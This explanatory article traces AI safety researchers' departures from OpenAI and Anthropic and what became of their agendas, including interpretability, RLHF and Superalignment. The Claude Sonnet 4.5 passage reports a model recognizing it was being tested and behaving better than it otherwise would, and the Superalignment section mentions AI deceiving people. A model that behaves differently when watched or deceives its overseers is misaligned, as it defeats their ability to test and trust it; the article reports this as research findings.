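# AI safety researchers who leave frontier labs and continue their work in new organizations

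## What does it mean for a safety agenda to leave a lab?

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to keep control of them when they do not. Much of it takes place inside frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train some of the most capable AI models. Since the end of 2020, many safety researchers have left these companies and taken up similar work at a rival, a start-up, a nonprofit or a government institute. Anthropic began this way, when Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues in December 2020. A recent example is Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the research group Timaeus launched in 2026.

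A safety agenda is a research programme with its own question, method and leading people, aimed at making AI systems safe. Knowing where a researcher went is not enough to know what became of the agenda, because it can continue at the lab after its founder leaves, or end while the founder does well elsewhere.

### RLHF, scalable oversight and interpretability

Most of these agendas grew out of a few lines of work. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the lab trains the first model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Amodei, published an early version in 2017.

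RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, such as writing a very long proof. One such method is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. Geoffrey Irving proposed it at OpenAI in 2018 with Christiano and Amodei.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers record what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, then change parts of the computation to see which ones affect the answer. This requires the model's parameters, which labs rarely share with outsiders.

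### What can walk out of the door

A safety agenda consists of a question, a method, people, code, models, data and compute (the processor time a team can use to train and run models). For example, OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. That December, the team published a paper on weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers trained a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

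Anyone can take up the question and method in a published paper. Researchers who leave also know things that papers omit, such as which variants failed and which results looked fragile, though confidentiality duties limit how much of this they may use. Code normally belongs to the employer, but someone who has written an experiment once can write it again. The lab keeps the strong model, the compute, and the training data, including any human judgements it paid for.

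Researchers who leave a lab can find substitutes for its models. Rival labs have strong models of their own, and anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models. Sometimes the former employer offers help. When Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, the company offered him funding, compute credits and early access to models. Meyer's (2024) *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* reports that Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the help "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence."

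How much an agenda loses by leaving a lab depends heavily on its method. Resolution focuses on theory and small, rigorous experiments. It plans to pay for access to existing AI models and for low- and medium-scale computing, with "no large training runs". A team that needs to train several versions of a large model and compare them faces a much harder move.

### How a lab funds its own research

A university group with a grant has a sum of money and an end date. A team inside a lab usually has instead a headcount (the number of people it may employ), a share of the compute, and a manager who reports to someone with influence. Executives can change all of these within weeks.

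OpenAI's procedure is the best documented. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, described it in a 2025 podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, review and rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. The research staff of about 500 learn the priorities partly from what the two men say and partly from how much compute each project gets. Chen said the hardest decisions concern projects that "we just can't fund right now".

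OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could request extra "flex" compute for work they started between budgets. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the Superalignment team who said senior managers routinely refused its flex requests, even though the company had publicly pledged the team a fifth of the compute it had when it made the pledge. These refusals stopped the team's larger experiments while the team still existed.

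Giving researchers too little compute can have the same effect as refusing them. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times story in The Irish Times, cites people close to OpenAI who said that researchers outside the work on language models often received no compute, or too little to validate their ideas. Chen rejected the general charge and said that long-term research still took the majority of the company's compute. Safety agendas mostly study language models, so this shortage may not have affected them, but too little compute can stall safety work in the same way. A refusal may also be a judgement about the idea, which the person refused is badly placed to assess. In the same story, Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, asked for more staff and compute and did not get them, and people familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with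 his scientific approach.

Support can also end when personnel change. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025. OpenAI announced neither move, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. The second became public because Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson then said several teams now shared the preparedness work.

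People can disagree about whether a safety team still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut Preparedness down at the end of July. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for the separate subjects, only whether that arrangement amounts to a team.

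A reorganization is weak evidence that a lab is hostile to safety. OpenAI also broke up its robotics team in 2026 and moved the staff into larger groups, which the company said would speed up the work (Ryan, *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*). Chen gave a similar reason in July 2026 for placing the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a new vice president of research and safety, saying they would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. Critics answered, in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. Both claims may be true. Researchers close to model training can change it more easily, but they may find it harder to keep working on a question that their managers consider a distraction. After a reorganization, it helps to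 know whether anyone still works on the question as a main job and has enough compute to do so.

### Why researchers leave

Departures fall into four kinds, and only one of them fits the popular story of a lab starving its safety researchers.

In some cases the lab withdrew support. Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had at times been "struggling for compute". Five people backed this account to Kahn. Leike also objected to the company's priorities as a whole, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", so his case belongs partly to the next kind.

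Other researchers disagreed with their company's direction, regardless of what happened to their own projects. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024), said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. A bigger budget for his own team would not have solved the problem he describes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), which is that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

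Researchers who are fired choose neither when they leave nor on what terms. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said that they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. They told The Wall Street Journal (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*) that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they had been pressing the company to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right from what either side has published.

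The fourth kind is personal, such as a wish for different work or colleagues, money, or health. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and return to "hands-on technical work". He added, "I’m not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research" (Fortune, 2025). Six months later he moved to Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief.

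Brundage's departure from OpenAI is hard to classify. He wrote that the company had placed tighter limits on what he could publish, and that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from industry. OpenAI broke up his team as he left, so it is unclear whether the company had already lost interest in the work or just did not replace him. Meyer suggested another motive, the transfer of Brundage's economics group to a newly hired chief economist, but this was a guess, and Brundage had not mentioned it.

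Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who left, and they have reasons to slant it. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would change it. A polite farewell from before that date is therefore poor evidence that someone left on good terms. Founders have the opposite incentive, to emphasize disagreements, because they have to justify starting a new organization. Employers also choose how to describe a departure. OpenAI (2020) explained Amodei's exit as the start of a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", while Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* traces the founding of Anthropic to disagreements over safety. Statements against the speaker's interest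 deserve more weight, as do accounts that colleagues confirm.

### Five tests and four outcomes

Whether an agenda survived is a different question from why its people left, and five tests help to answer it.

- Someone still pursues the same question. Team names are a poor guide here, since a group can keep the word "alignment" in its title and study something else.
- The people who began the agenda still lead it. Others can continue the work, but they lack much of the unwritten knowledge.
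- The researchers publish their results, so that outsiders can check and extend them. A move can improve matters on this score, as Brundage hoped.
- Experiments run at a comparable scale. The fair comparison is with what the method requires: a proof loses little on a small budget, whereas a finding about very capable models may not show up in weak ones.
- A frontier lab can still use the results when it trains its models. Inside a lab, or at a rival one, colleagues down the hall can adopt a technique. A nonprofit has to persuade a company that owes it nothing.

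An agenda must pass the first test to survive at all, and the other tests measure how well it survived. Agendas often do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, a nonprofit may publish all its work without changing any model, while a lab may use a method in its products but publish little about it.

An agenda is *preserved* if one organization carries on all of it, and *duplicated* if both the old lab and the researchers who left do. It is *split* if parts of it go to different places and nobody pursues the whole. It has *ended* if nobody works on the question any more. Outsiders may be unable to tell preservation from duplication, because labs seldom announce that they have stopped a line of work and don't announce that they are continuing one in private. An agenda's status can also change over time. Two organizations may share an agenda one year, and only one,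 or neither, may still be working on it two years later.

The main moves since 2020 are these.

| Who | When | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | December 2020 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | January 2021 | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center (nonprofit) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | OpenAI | AI Futures Project (nonprofit) |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-lead of Superalignment | May 2024 | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence (start-up) |
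| Jan Leike, co-lead of Superalignment | May 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | OpenAI | Independent policy research |
| Geoffrey Irving and colleagues | 2026 | UK AISI (Irving earlier at OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | Resolution (nonprofit) |
| Joe Benton | August 2026 | Anthropic | METR (nonprofit) |
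| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI | No new employer announced when the news broke |

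## What did the founders of Anthropic take with them from OpenAI?

Seven people left OpenAI in December 2020 to start Anthropic, and several colleagues joined them in the following months. Dario Amodei had set OpenAI's research direction with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. His sister Daniela worked on safety and policy, Jack Clark was policy director, and Chris Olah led the interpretability team. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown had worked on scaling up language models.

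The founders already knew how to work together. In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Daniela Amodei said that she and her brother had managed the other five founders at OpenAI, and that she thought most of them had reported to both siblings. Brown and McCandlish had been roommates, and Kaplan and McCandlish had worked together during their PhDs. OpenAI lost nearly a complete branch of its management, and the founders took with them working habits that a new organization normally needs years to form.

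### What the founders had worked on

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The loss $L$ fell along a smooth curve as they added compute $C$, roughly

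$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

so ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11%. With a curve this regular, researchers could forecast how good a larger model would be before paying to train it. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, followed in May 2020, with Brown as first author of the paper.

Amodei had also co-written the 2017 paper on RLHF. In September 2020 he and others at OpenAI applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts, and human evaluators preferred the model's summaries to those the posters had written.

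The founders kept this knowledge, while GPT-3, the human judgements and the compute stayed with OpenAI.

### Why they left

In a friendly announcement, OpenAI quoted Amodei telling colleagues that both sides shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work). It also named Mira Murati head of research, product and partnerships, and Sam Altman called safety a key part of her new role.

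In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said the argument at OpenAI had been about how to commercialize AI and make deals like Microsoft's 2019 investment. He denied that his group had left because it disliked that investment, which journalists often give as the cause of the split, or that it had opposed commercialization, since he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He and his allies had come to believe that scaling would work and that safety had to go with it. He thought that OpenAI was coming round to scaling and that safety had always been part of its messaging. In remarks that NDTV reported, he said more bluntly that for all its talk of doing AI the right way, OpenAI had not convinced him that its commitment was serious.

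In April 2026 The New Yorker reported on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei had kept at OpenAI, which show that the Microsoft deal mattered more than his denial suggests. OpenAI's charter promised that if another developer came close to building AGI safely first, OpenAI would stop competing with that developer and help it, a commitment known as "merge and assist". Tech Brew, summarizing the report, describes keeping this promise as Amodei's chief safety demand during the negotiations. According to the passage Zvi quotes in his blog post *OpenAI #16*, Altman agreed to the demand, but as the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any such merger. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told the magazine that he did not remember this.

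The denial and the notes are compatible if Amodei accepted Microsoft's money but objected to one term of the contract. That term cannot fully explain his departure, though, because he stayed for about 18 months afterwards.

Relations between those involved got worse in that time. According to passages Zvi quotes, Altman summoned both Amodeis and told them that a senior executive had reported them for plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied having said so. Altman recalls accusing the pair only of "political behavior". According to the Wall Street Journal's account, which eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* summarizes, Altman accused them of organizing negative feedback about him to the board. Amodei also learned of a private pact under which Altman would resign if Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both asked him to. All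 three men have confirmed that the pact existed, although Brockman called it informal.

eWeek also gives Amodei's conditions for staying. He wanted to report directly to the board and never to work with Brockman again, and OpenAI refused both. These are demands about who would supervise him. Neither one concerns staff or compute for a research programme.

In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), Dario Amodei said that he and OpenAI's leaders had disagreed about safety, but that this alone was "not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he could not trust the people he worked for. Daniela Amodei gave a milder account, telling a Stanford audience that the founders had been running towards something rather than away from something.

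Amodei had reasons to be gracious toward OpenAI in 2020, and now that he runs its closest competitor, he has reasons to be harsh. His notes are better evidence than the interviews because he wrote them while he still worked there. One reads, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." But the notes give only one side of the quarrel. Andrew Marantz, who wrote the New Yorker report with Ronan Farrow, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found an accumulation of small patterns but no single conclusive piece of evidence.

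The founders of Anthropic therefore left because of a dispute over trust and direction, and "deprioritized agenda" is a poor description of their departure. They took with them research agendas that OpenAI was still supporting. None of these accounts says that OpenAI refused compute or staff to interpretability or RLHF, and the company published work on both in 2020. Amodei co-led its research and was better placed than almost anyone to protect the projects he cared about. The safety commitment he fought hardest for was a rule about how the company should behave near AGI, which no research team could have carried out.

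### Interpretability, from image classifiers to Claude

Olah's team at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers had built in 2014 to recognize what is in a photograph. The team's paper *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, proposed that such a network contains features, which are units that respond to something a person can name, such as a curve or a dog's head, and that the connections between features form circuits that people can understand. One circuit detects cars by combining detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responds when the windows are at the top of the shape and the wheels at the bottom. The team also found that some neurons respond to unrelated things, a problem that would occupy the field for years. One neuron fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

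In January 2021, weeks after Olah's departure, the team published a test of its approach. The researchers set the connections of a small network by hand, based on their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves, and the hand-built network detected curves much as the trained one did. Several of Olah's co-authors were still at OpenAI, and that March they described neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man.

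Olah lost little by changing employer at this stage, because InceptionV1 was public and his method consisted largely of studying one network closely. At Anthropic he moved to transformers, the architecture behind GPT-3 and all current chatbots. Anthropic's first paper on the subject, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), used toy transformers with at most two layers, which the researchers trained themselves. In the two-layer models they found a circuit that they named an induction head. When a word recurs in a text, the circuit finds the earlier occurrence and predicts whatever came next there.

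In March 2022 the group followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads appeared at the same time as a sudden improvement in the models' ability to pick up patterns from their input. In the smallest models, removing the heads took the ability away, which showed that the heads caused the improvement. For the larger models, the researchers' only evidence was that the two changes happened at the same time.

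The researchers then returned to the neurons that respond to unrelated things. In September 2022, using very small artificial networks, they showed that a network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons, provided that few features are active at once. They called this superposition, and it explained why reading single neurons had worked so unevenly.

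Sparse autoencoders were their way of undoing it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activations $x$ of the model under study, rewrites them as a much longer list of features $f_i$, and rebuilds the activations as $\hat{x}$ from that list. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, the second penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In October 2023 Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer and decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, most of them far easier to interpret than the neurons. Separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A few weeks earlier, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside the large labs, had published a similar method and applied it to small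 open-weight models.

From here on the work needed a lab's resources. In May 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was then selling. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held its activation at ten times the usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to deception or to security flaws in code. The researchers knew they had found only a fraction of the model's features, and estimated that finding the rest with the same technique would take far more compute than training the model had.

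In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for linking features into chains of steps. The researchers replaced part of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute made of 30 million features and drew a graph of which features influenced which. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer became Sacramento. The method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The programme was still active in July 2026, when a paper on verbalizable representations came out.

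Olah's interpretability research moved to Anthropic about as completely as any work in the history of these departures. He brought the question and the method with him, his team kept publishing, and its experiments grew from a public image classifier to models that Anthropic had built. The results have also reached the people who decide on releases. Before Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers found internal features connected with the model recognizing that it was being tested. Suppressing them made the model misbehave more often in some cases, which suggested that ordinary tests had made it look better behaved than it was.

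OpenAI returned to interpretability after two quiet years, partly with a technique that Anthropic had helped to develop. In May 2023 its researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, and in June 2024 they trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Interpretability thus became another agenda that both labs pursued. The field was small enough that one team's move mattered a great deal. Even in 2024, Amodei guessed that only about 100 people worldwide worked on this kind of interpretability.

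### RLHF at both companies

Neither company stopped working on RLHF. OpenAI kept the human comparisons it had gathered and most of the people who knew how to use them. In early 2022 it published InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach.

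Anthropic had to start again with its own models and paid raters. For a paper published in April 2022, its researchers trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and collected separate judgements on whether answers were helpful and whether they were harmless. The two goals conflicted, because a model that refuses everything is harmless but unhelpful. The researchers also found that RLHF made small models worse at standard tests and large ones slightly better, which removed one common reason for companies to avoid it.

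In December 2022 Anthropic departed from OpenAI's recipe with a method it called Constitutional AI. Amodei explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that ordinary RLHF trains a model towards an average of many people's unstated preferences. In Constitutional AI, an AI system compares answers using a written list of principles that people can read and amend, and its choices train the model. Anthropic still uses human judgements. Amodei wanted an alternative because he thought people could not supply enough good judgements to keep up with the compute, so any method that relied on them would eventually need help from a scalable oversight technique such as debate.

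Commercial interest probably explains why work on RLHF continued so easily at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that sells a chatbot needs answers that customers like, whatever its managers think about safety. Interpretability had no customers in 2021 and depended much more on a particular group wanting to do it. RLHF's commercial appeal also makes it a doubtful success as a safety agenda. Amodei described it as good at producing what people prefer after a brief look, which may differ from what they want in the long run.

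### The cost of keeping compute

The founders of Anthropic needed more money to leave OpenAI than a theorist such as Paul Christiano did, because they believed that the most capable and most dangerous models would always be the ones trained with the most compute. On that view, a group that wants to study such models has to buy the compute or work for someone who does. By the 2020 scaling curve, each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute.

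OpenAI had said that the new project would probably focus on research, and for two years it did. Anthropic says the first version of its chatbot, Claude, was ready in the summer of 2022, but that it held Claude back for fear of starting an AI race. It released Claude in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT had started that race. Anthropic's need for money grew quickly, as the amounts it raised show.

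| Date | Amount raised | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX |
| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital, a venture firm |
| September 2023 | Up to $4 billion | Amazon |
| November 2024 | $4 billion | Amazon |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed, a venture firm |
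| September 2025 | $13 billion | Iconiq, an investment firm |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and Coatue, an investment firm |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Stock-market listing |

The first investors were people who worried about AI risk or, in Bankman-Fried's case, had publicly committed to giving their money away. Cloud companies invested later, and they also supply the machines on which Anthropic runs its models.

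Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record offering, larger than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close and had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The seven founders together hold about 10%, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The prospectus warned investors that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it.

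Besides access to compute, Amodei gave another justification on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that arguing with a boss about the boss's vision is unproductive, and that it works better to build a company on your own vision and let others copy what succeeds. He calls this a "race to the top". The clearest example in its favour is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which tied each step up in a model's dangerous capabilities to stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within eight months.

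### Pressure on Anthropic in 2026

The argument for leaving OpenAI was partly that commercial interests would wear down its commitments. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports in its headline that by February 2026 Dario Amodei admitted his own company struggled with the same problem. Daniela Amodei told a Stanford audience that safety and revenue conflict less than people expect, because the businesses that provide most of Anthropic's income do not want unreliable models. She said the remaining conflict is about timing, because models now improve so quickly that the company sometimes has to keep a finished one from customers while it works out the risks. It did so in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws.

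On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with an open letter. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for him and the organization to let values govern actions under constant pressure to set them aside. He gave no example. He planned to study poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his work and accurately told CNN that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards, but did not address what he had written.

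Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer hold back a model if the company lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead committed to publishing safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models. Kaplan, one of the seven founders, defended the change to Time, arguing that stopping would help nobody while others raced ahead.

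That defence is hard to reconcile with the race to the top, the theory that Anthropic's good practices would spread because rivals would want to match them. Rivals did copy the form of the policy, but none made a firm enough commitment to stop, and Anthropic concluded that it could not be the only company to make one. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise it would have broken was worth little, and that published risk reports at least let outsiders see what it is doing. Even so, competition led Anthropic to weaken the most important part of the policy, the commitment to stop.

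But in the same month, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude to fire autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance. According to WNYC Studios, the Pentagon declared the company a national security risk, Anthropic sued, and OpenAI took over the contract.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September got far more attention than Sharma's. He was 27 and worked not on safety but on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts, which accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that the company did not immediately comment. By the day of the stock-market listing, he had pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi.

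Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of Coxon's interview with The Wall Street Journal, says that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and that he found its efforts sincere. He had come to think that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Joe Benton had given much the same reason for leaving Anthropic's safety team a month earlier. In 2020, Anthropic's founders believed that OpenAI's leaders were untrustworthy and that better people could run such a company well, whereas Coxon thinks that replacing the people does not help much.

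The most informative reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His admission deserves some weight because someone in his position gains nothing by making it. It also shows that senior safety staff can contradict the company's public optimism and keep their jobs.

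Neither Sharma nor Coxon took a safety agenda to another organization. Sharma left research, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Anthropic has gained more safety researchers than it is known to have lost. Jan Leike, one of those who joined, started a new alignment team there.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise makes no exception for when a competitor keeps going, which is the situation the February rewrite was about.

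## What happened to the Superalignment agenda after OpenAI dissolved the team?

Leike's new team at Anthropic took up an agenda that OpenAI had launched less than a year earlier. OpenAI had announced a timeline for the work and how much of its compute it would commit, so outsiders can compare those promises with what followed.

### The plan for an automated researcher

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the goal of solving, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people. The company argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would fail for such systems because people could no longer judge their answers. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, run it on a vast amount of compute, and have it work out how to align its more capable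 successors.

That system would have to be trustworthy. The team proposed to train it with scalable oversight and to study how a model's behaviour on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks they cannot. The team would automatically search the trained model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal computations, and would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

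Leike explained the plan that month to the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He divided alignment research into two kinds of task. One is ordinary engineering, such as coding an experiment, running it and reading the results, which he expected the AI industry to automate anyway. The other is deciding what to try, such as which experiment would improve scalable oversight or what to work on after finishing a paper. He saw automating these decisions as the special job of alignment researchers. His timetable had the team knowing which techniques it would use by mid-2025 and mostly finishing the automated researcher by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it.

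Filan raised a common objection. An AI that can solve alignment must be creative, able to plan, and good at thinking about how AI systems deceive people, which roughly describes a dangerous AI. If researchers could already trust such an AI, there might be little left for it to solve. Leike replied that the work could be cut into small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiments for a given paper, none of which would require an AI with long-term goals of its own. Filan doubted that anyone could choose a good next experiment without the larger aim in mind. Leike answered that people would judge whether each suggestion looked better than their own ideas. The plan therefore relies on people recognizing good research, which they do least reliably on the vague questions that Leike most wanted to automate.

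### The 20% pledge

OpenAI worded its compute pledge in two ways on the page announcing the Superalignment team. It first promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort", which commits the compute to the team. Further down, it promised the same share, over four years, to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute, so under the second wording it could count compute that any of its teams used on the problem.

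Leike told Filan that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI had access to or had placed purchase orders for, so the 20% included machines that had not arrived. He said OpenAI wanted a number large enough to show it was serious but small enough to leave enough compute to train frontier models. He thought the pledge might exceed all other spending on alignment in the world combined. He also said the team was still learning how to spend compute wisely and might turn out to need much less.

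According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly all of it in the fourth. All of his half-dozen sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% and that its quarterly budgets were far lower. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team that its requests for extra "flex" compute had been denied, and Mira Murati, then the technology chief, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn.

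According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

Since the team lasted only ten months, OpenAI could reconcile that figure with its pledge by reading the pledge as leaving most of the compute to the fourth year. But it did not offer this defence to Kahn, whose questions it left unanswered. The defence also fits badly with the refused requests. A team still learning how to use compute may reasonably start with a small share, but this one was asking for more and had experiments waiting. By dissolving the team, OpenAI removed the most obvious recipient of the remaining compute.

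Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the staff revolted, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never came back to work at OpenAI and had no part in directing the team after that, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. The sources said only he had enough influence inside the company to win arguments about the team's compute. One source disputed this account and said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, OpenAI was not keeping its pledge even while the team had Sutskever's support. Both accounts may be partly true if the shortage existed from the start and then worsened.

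All of these people spoke anonymously, and those who had worked on the team had a reason to think it deserved more. Their agreement on the main point is still strong evidence, because OpenAI could have refuted them with a single number. Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike's resignation. They thanked him, promised to keep "elevating our safety work", and described an approach based more on rigorous testing of models in development than on theories about future ones. According to Kahn, the reply did not mention the 20%.

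### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's best-known result needed no superhuman AI, which partly explains why the agenda could move so easily. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI.

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. These labels contain mistakes.
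2. They trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best it could do. They called this score the ceiling.

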